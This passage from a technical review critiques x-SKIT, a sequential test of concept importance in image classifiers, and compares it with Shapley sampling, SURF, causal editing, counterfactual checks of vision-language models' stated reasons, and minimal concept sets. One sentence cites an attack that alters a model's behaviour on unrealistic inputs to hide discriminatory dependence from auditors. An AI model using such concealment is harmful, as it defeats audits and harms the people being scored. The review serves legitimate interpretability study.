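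The bound is uninformative for the sampler that Teneggi and Sulam use. The true distribution of outputs is normally continuous, while the estimated one is concentrated on the outputs of a finite list of images. The probability of drawing one of these outputs is 0 under the true distribution and 1 under the estimated one, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum.

*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* calls such worst-case bounds too pessimistic. For betting tests, it considers how much the errors favour the bettor in each round. A similar argument works for x-SKIT. If the bettor's expected payoff under the intended null is at most ε per round, the probability of a false positive within T rounds is at most

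α · exp(Tε).

If ε = 0.002, about the long-run figure in the example with 200 and 2,000 images, the limit is 7.5% after 200 rounds, 37% after 1,000, and 100% after about 1,500. Unlike total variation, this measure doesn't penalise a sampler just for using a finite list of images. It also allows errors to cancel, since both outputs in a round of x-SKIT come from the estimated sampler and a mistake that affects both in the same way does no harm. However, the user doesn't know ε, because calculating it would require the true distributions.

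The main improvement in that paper doesn't carry over to x-SKIT, because it comes from the predictor whose errors those tests compare. As that predictor is trained on more data, its output depends less and less on an irrelevant feature, so mistakes in the simulated values eventually have little effect. In x-SKIT, the bettor compares the outputs of a fixed classifier, so there is no second source of protection against those mistakes.

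Some tests don't need a sampler. Shah and Peters propose predicting X and Y separately from Z, then checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. Their test, which CUTTIE uses for network units, is approximately valid in large samples if both predictions are reasonably accurate. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) develops sequential tests that work similarly. These sequential tests could be an alternative to c-SKIT, but they can't replace x-SKIT for a single scan because they test a population.

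### Is the sampler good enough in practice?

Teneggi and Sulam reasonably argue that working with concepts makes estimating the sampler manageable. An image may have more than 100,000 pixels, and learning to redraw some of them given the rest can take a generative model that needs a lot of compute. They test at most about 20 concepts, and their sampler only has to return embeddings, not images.

Data for the sampler are also easy to obtain, since it needs no labels. Berrett and colleagues find that, if the conditional distribution belongs to a known family with k parameters, the excess false positives are small when the number of unlabelled examples is much larger than n · k, where n is the number of draws in the test. With 200 draws and 20 parameters, the sampler needs many more than 4,000 examples. Without a known family, the error shrinks more slowly as examples are added, especially when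 the user holds many variables fixed.

A large collection can still contain few relevant images. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so a combination of several unusual attributes may match only a few dozen. A radiologist who asks about a large nodule with marked spiculation may likewise find few matching images in a big archive.

Better generative models may help, as Teneggi and Sulam suggest. They chose the density estimate partly because it adapts to a new list of concepts with almost no extra computation, while a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model (two common kinds of generative model) would need retraining for each list. A generative model can produce unlimited new embeddings, but it also learns from a finite collection. Drawing more embeddings doesn't reduce its errors, so a long enough test would detect them just as it detects an accidental gap between two pools.

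Teneggi and Sulam concede that their tests require samplers and that these may be hard to learn in some settings. But they don't say or measure how far the false positive rate could rise above α. They could have measured this on their Gaussian data, where they know which null hypotheses are true, by replacing the exact draws with the density estimate and nearest neighbours that they use for photographs.

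## Does a significant concept mean that the model used it?

Even with a perfect sampler, rejecting the local null shows only that the output depends on the concept's score among embeddings that occur in the data. Users often want to know whether the model used the concept, meaning that its output would have been different if the concept had changed and the rest of the image had stayed the same.

### A counter that ignores the green fives

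In the digit experiment, x-SKIT found that green fives mattered to the predicted number of red threes whenever the image had an orange three. Suppose we replace the trained network with a program that counts red threes and ignores every other digit. Fixing the green fives still changes how often the sampler's images contain an extra red three, so the program's output shifts in the same way as the network's and x-SKIT rejects the null just as often. But painting over the green fives in any image would not change the program's count.

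The rejection is correct because the null hypothesis is about dependence, but a larger conditioning set can remove that dependence. If S also contains the number of red threes, the program's output no longer depends on the fives. To choose such a set, however, the user must know what the model uses and have a concept for it. Suppose the malignancy score is computed only from a nodule's density, dense nodules tend to be spiculated, and density isn't on the radiologist's list. Unless the other concepts happen to account for density, the score will depend on spiculation for every S the radiologist can choose.

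### Auditors and engineers want different things

Teneggi and Sulam want their tests to expose dependence on sensitive attributes such as sex. Suppose a model scores job applicants' photographs using only hair length. Women in the data tend to have longer hair, so the distribution of scores differs by sex. A heatmap would mark the hair but would not show this difference. An auditor who wants to know whether scores differ between men and women needs the dependence test, while an engineer who has to repair the model needs to know that it uses hair length.

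Researchers have had much the same disagreement about Shapley values, which require filling in the features that are still hidden. Conditional sampling draws the hidden features from cases that match the revealed ones, as x-SKIT does with concepts. Interventional sampling draws them from the whole population, which breaks their correlations with the revealed features.

Suppose the malignancy score simply equals the nodule's size and ignores spiculation. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and this nodule has a value of 1 for each. The Shapley values are:

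| Sampling | Size | Spiculation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |

With conditional sampling, revealing spiculation first raises the expected size, and therefore the expected score, from 0 to 0.8. Revealing it second adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.4.

Critics of conditional sampling object that spiculation gets 40% of the credit although it doesn't appear in the model's formula. The explanation also changes if the same model is used in a hospital where size and spiculation are unrelated. These critics want an explanation of the model's mechanism, which is the same in both hospitals.

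Defenders reply that interventional sampling feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a tiny nodule with the spikes of a large one. Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that a very non-linear model can behave unpredictably on such inputs, so its outputs there may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones. The paper also cites an attack in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. An auditor who relied on interventional sampling could clear a model that discriminates on every real case. Using only realistic replacements would help, but it requires an accurate model of the data, which brings back the difficulty of estimating a sampler.

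The disagreement is clearest when two features are identical in every scan. Two models that differ only in which of these features they use then give the same output for every patient. Conditional Shapley values are the same for both models, while interventional Shapley values give all the credit to the feature the model uses. An auditor of past decisions has no reason to treat the models differently, but someone deciding whether to install one in a new hospital does, because the two features may differ there.

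x-SKIT is on the conditional side of this debate, but the user's control over S makes it more flexible than a conditional Shapley value. In the example with size and spiculation, spiculation matters if S is empty and doesn't matter if S = {size}. The second result correctly reflects what the model does. A user who can name the likely rivals of a concept can therefore get closer to the question of use, though never all the way, since an unnamed rival could always remain.

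### Does the score measure the concept?

The word attached to a score can also be wrong, as with CLIP's scores for birds' body parts. Vectors learned from example pictures have other problems.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), tested how much an explanation depends on the probe dataset, the labelled pictures that define the concepts. They explained the same ResNet18, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). One simple method predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts. It linked "hockey arena" to grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, but to playthings and roads with Pascal. Another method, which labels single neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool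 table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

They also used TCAV's method to learn two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each dataset. The vectors recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. (AUC is the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it.) But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the two scores for "box" would be almost uncorrelated. Two radiologists who collected different example pictures would then be using x-SKIT to test different quantities under the same name.

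Real embeddings are spread unevenly, so the scores may be more similar than the vectors are. Two vectors can differ greatly in directions where the data hardly vary, and this has little effect on the scores. A user can check this by computing both scores on the same images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

Their second finding concerns how hard concepts are to recognise. They trained linear classifiers on a standard network's features to detect each concept, and compared the results with how well the scene network recognised its classes. The measure was average precision, adjusted for how common each label is:

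| Data | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 2.3% | 65.9% |

One explanation of "bathroom" used the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, since a model can hardly recognise bathrooms by first recognising toilets if toilets are harder to recognise.

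This argument seems too strong. A model could combine weak evidence for a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a confident judgement about the room, even if it often gets each object wrong on its own. But the finding still raises a concern about x-SKIT. If a network recognises bathrooms much better than toilets, its "toilet" score may mostly measure how much the picture looks like a bathroom. The test would then find "toilet" important for a reason that has little to do with toilets. The bird attributes in the table come from the same collection that Teneggi and Sulam used, which supports their decision to take the concept scores for that collection from human annotations.

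Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied 125 people recruited online. Participants correctly recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when an explanation used eight concepts, and 57% when it used 32. Most preferred explanations with at most 32 concepts. They predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60% of the time with explanations made of example images, but results varied widely between participants, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. Teneggi and Sulam cite this work in support of short lists, and their 14 to 20 concepts are well below the limit of 32, though a short list may leave out what the model relies on.

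### Does a list of concepts account for the output?

A faithful explanation reflects how the model actually computes its output. To test whether explanations from concept-discovery methods are faithful, Kumar and Ahuja try to rebuild the model's output from them. Their measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's score by its stated importance for a class, adds the products, and compares the sums with the model's class scores. One of its two error measures is the share of probability that ends up on the wrong classes.

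They first checked SURF against two older measures, using explanations whose quality they knew. The best possible explanation consists of the weights of the model's own final layer. They then made the importances random, and finally the concept vectors as well. This table shows how often the rebuilt output picked the same class as the model, with SURF's probability error in the last column:

| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF | SURF's error |
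|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own weights | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Everything random | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

ICE's measure ignores the importances, so it can't detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network to rebuild the embedding, and it gave the fully random explanation a much higher score than the perfect one. The second row also shows that picking the right class is a weak standard. With random importances, the rebuilt output nearly always ranked the right class first but misplaced 86% of the probability.

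Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, to explain a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects. The best method, a sparse autoencoder, had an error of 0.195, and the worst had 0.93. ICE matched the model's class for 98.9% of images but had an error of 0.63. For a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

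SURF is a demanding test because it assumes that contributions add up. A method whose importances were all twice as large as they should be would do badly even if it ranked the concepts perfectly. x-SKIT doesn't produce contributions that add up, so SURF can't score it. Even so, a list of ten significant concepts could leave most of the output unexplained, because each x-SKIT result is about one concept. A user could check this by fixing the scores of all ten concepts at once and measuring how much the output still varies.

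### A significant effect can be tiny

Rejection times don't measure the size of an effect, as the earlier example with brightness showed, and x-SKIT can even report a tiny effect while missing a much larger one. Suppose that, for scans with this nodule's size, the malignancy score averages 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The radiologist tests two concepts:

| | Spiculation | Cavity |
|---|---|---|
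| Scores with the concept also fixed | all around 0.302 | 95% around 0.300, 5% around 0.900 |
| Change in the average score | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Rounds needed to reach a wealth of 20 | about 15 | more than 1,000 |

These are our calculations for a bettor who already knows both distributions and uses a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth. The bettor stakes half their wealth on spiculation and all of it on the cavity.

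Spiculation passes the test quickly because its shift, though tiny, is twice the standard deviation. No doctor would treat a patient differently because of a change from 0.300 to 0.302. Knowing about the cavity changes the average 15 times as much, and it turns a low score into a high one in one scan out of 20. With the limit of 200 rounds that Teneggi and Sulam used on photographs, x-SKIT would very probably report spiculation and miss the cavity.

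If the hospital follows up every nodule that scores above 0.5, the share of draws above 0.5 is a more useful number. This share stays at 0% for spiculation and rises from about 0% to 5% for the cavity. The user can calculate it from the same draws that x-SKIT uses, but the test's guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Changing the concept in the image

Changing a concept and running the model again is a more direct way to test whether the model used it. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, using the classifier, a generator that edits an image to match a list of concepts, and a causal model of how the concepts affect each other. For a given image, they calculate the probability that the classifier would have changed its answer if a concept had been different, which they call the probability of sufficiency.

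They tried it on CelebA face photographs with a classifier that labels people as young or old. For people classified as young, these single changes switched the answer to "old":

| Change | Probability of switching |
|---|---|
| Grey hair | 0.318 |
| Adding glasses | 0.002 |
| Removing make-up | 0.000 |
| Making the person old | 0.972 |

Grey hair had a much larger effect for men (0.58) than for women (0.18). From these numbers, the user can see what change would flip the decision, which x-SKIT doesn't show. They can also contradict gradients. For a second classifier, which labels faces as attractive, TCAV's score for arched eyebrows was 0.98 among men classified as unattractive, suggesting that arched eyebrows raise the classifier's "attractive" score for nearly all of them. In the edited images of young men, adding arched eyebrows switched the answer to "attractive" only 0.3% of the time,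 while removing them did so 21% of the time. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV score.

The edits may have influenced the results too. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the images with grey hair were poorer in quality, which could explain some of the switches. Adding a five o'clock shadow to young women made the classifier call them attractive 14% of the time. This could be a quirk of the classifier or a side effect of the generator. Running each photograph through the generator without changing any concept would help distinguish these explanations.

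The method does not bound false positives. It reports intervals, such as 0.970 to 0.973 for making a young person old, but these cover only the causal models that fit the data. They leave out generator errors and chance variation in the sample. The highest figure for grey hair, 0.81, comes from 43 men with glasses, so sampling alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.90.

A concept can also have a causal effect on the output without the model using it. In the digit images, the number of green fives affects whether an extra red three appears. If the causal model included this link, changing the fives would also change the red threes, and the fives would count as a cause of the output even for the program that ignores them. To test only for use, we have to hold the other concepts fixed. Bjøru and colleagues report results for make-up both with and without its effects on other concepts.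 Adding make-up made the classifier call a woman attractive with probability 0.41 if it could also affect the apparent shape of her nose and eyebrows, and 0.35 if only the make-up changed.

### Checking the reasons a model gives

Models that answer questions about images can state their reasons in words. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, turn those reasons into predictions to test:

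1. Ask the model a question about an image, then ask for the reason for its answer.
2. Have a language model pick out the visual features named in the reason.
3. Have an image editor change one of these features.
4. Ask the original question again, and have a language model judge whether the new answer and the new reason both fit the change.

The consistency score is the share of edits that pass both checks. Over 120 examples, it ranged across five models from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies. Unlike x-SKIT, the method tests whether the reason a model gives for an answer still holds when the image changes.

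The method doesn't measure how often it wrongly labels a reason faithful or unfaithful. The published confidence intervals are for the average score, which also depends on the judge. Using Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick out the features and judge the answers lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555. The method also doesn't compare these results with edits to features the model didn't mention. If those edits changed the answer just as often, a high score would be little evidence that the model's stated reasons were faithful.

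Some apparent failures may be reasonable predictions. A model that predicts "firefighter" because of the hose can reasonably make the same prediction without the hose if the person still wears the uniform. The edits also don't always change only one element, as the instructions require. One example in the instructions replaces the hose with a cello and also turns the man into a woman.

### Minimal sets of concepts

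Several concepts can matter together when none matters alone. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for two kinds of minimal set, meaning sets from which no concept can be dropped. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the method erases all other concepts on the list. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set that changes the prediction when erased. For one photograph of a ship, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction.

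Erasing a concept means editing the embedding so that the concept's score becomes 0. Canizales and colleagues propose a method that does this while keeping the other concepts' scores and changing the embedding as little as possible. For the zebra photograph with embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), erasing stripes and keeping grass gives (0, 0.6, 0). No photograph would produce this shortened embedding, which is why it was also a problem for integrated conceptual sensitivity. Kumar and Ahuja raise the same objection to deleting concepts in general, and add that setting a value to 0 may fail to remove a concept or may disturb others.

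Checking every combination would take too long, since a list of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one, so a single run of the head is enough to check a set. They support this assumption with experiments, but it would fail for a photograph that contains evidence against its own class, because restoring that evidence could change the prediction.

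If the assumption holds, this set is guaranteed to preserve or change the prediction under this way of erasing. This is evidence about necessity and sufficiency, which x-SKIT does not test. The guarantee is logical and has no error rate, and it doesn't cover whether the erased direction represents the word. "Sufficient" also needs care, because this way of erasing leaves in place every part of the embedding that the list doesn't describe. The ship's explanation is therefore "harbour" plus all of those undescribed parts.

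The searches often found hundreds of minimal sets per image, although ten or fewer were usually enough to cover all the images of a given behaviour. Some common sets are implausible explanations. For satellite images of water that CLIP mistook for forest, one of the five most widely shared sets was smoke, rat and duck. The model may have a strange association, or a search through so many combinations may find some that work by accident. Repeating the search with meaningless vectors would show how often sets work by accident.

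| Method | What it can establish | Bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| x-SKIT | The output depends on the concept's score, given S | false positive rate at most α, with exact draws |
| Causal framework | How likely a change in the concept is to flip the decision | none; intervals cover only the choice of causal model |
| Edits based on stated reasons | Whether an answer changes when its stated reason does | none for individual findings |
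| Minimal sets | Which concepts together preserve or change the prediction under erasure | none; exact if the head meets the assumption |

### Why rejecting nulls is not enough

A user might treat a low false positive rate as proof that the significant concepts play the role their names suggest. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests a similar inference for features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. People often name such a feature after whatever it responds to most. In this study, a feature passed if its link to a particular next word was more than four times as strong as expected from the word's overall frequency.

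The researchers first tried this rule on 16 meaningless features, such as random directions and scrambled copies of real features, and it rejected all of them. They then took the 600 features with the strongest links to words and removed each one from the model's activations, to see whether this harmed predictions of its word more than other predictions. The removal test supported the link for 45% of the 405 features with enough data, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but linked to other words. The rule therefore found some features that affected predictions of their word, but more than half of those tested showed no specific effect.

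This doesn't prove that the rest are irrelevant, because the removal test also misses real effects. To measure how often, the researchers applied it to directions they had constructed to affect a given word. It detected 90% of them in the smaller of the two language models, but these checks often failed in the larger one, so a negative result there is hard to interpret. Switching features on where they are normally inactive supported 65%, and at least one of the two tests supported 70%.

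x-SKIT has a stronger guarantee than the rule in this study, but its null hypothesis leaves the same gap. It doesn't even exclude meaningless concepts. A random direction in embedding space usually has some correlation with the output. If embeddings varied equally in ten directions and hardly at all in others, the correlation with a linear head's output would typically be about 0.3. The null of no dependence would be false, and a test that rejected it would be right to do so, although the concept means nothing. Running x-SKIT on vectors for random words or random sets of pictures would show whether "spiculation" stands out from them.

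The radiologist could test whether the classifier used spiculation by smoothing the edge of the nodule in the scan and running the classifier again. Smoothing a patch of healthy tissue by the same amount would show how much editing alone changes the score. A third edit, already known to change the score, would show whether the procedure can detect an effect.
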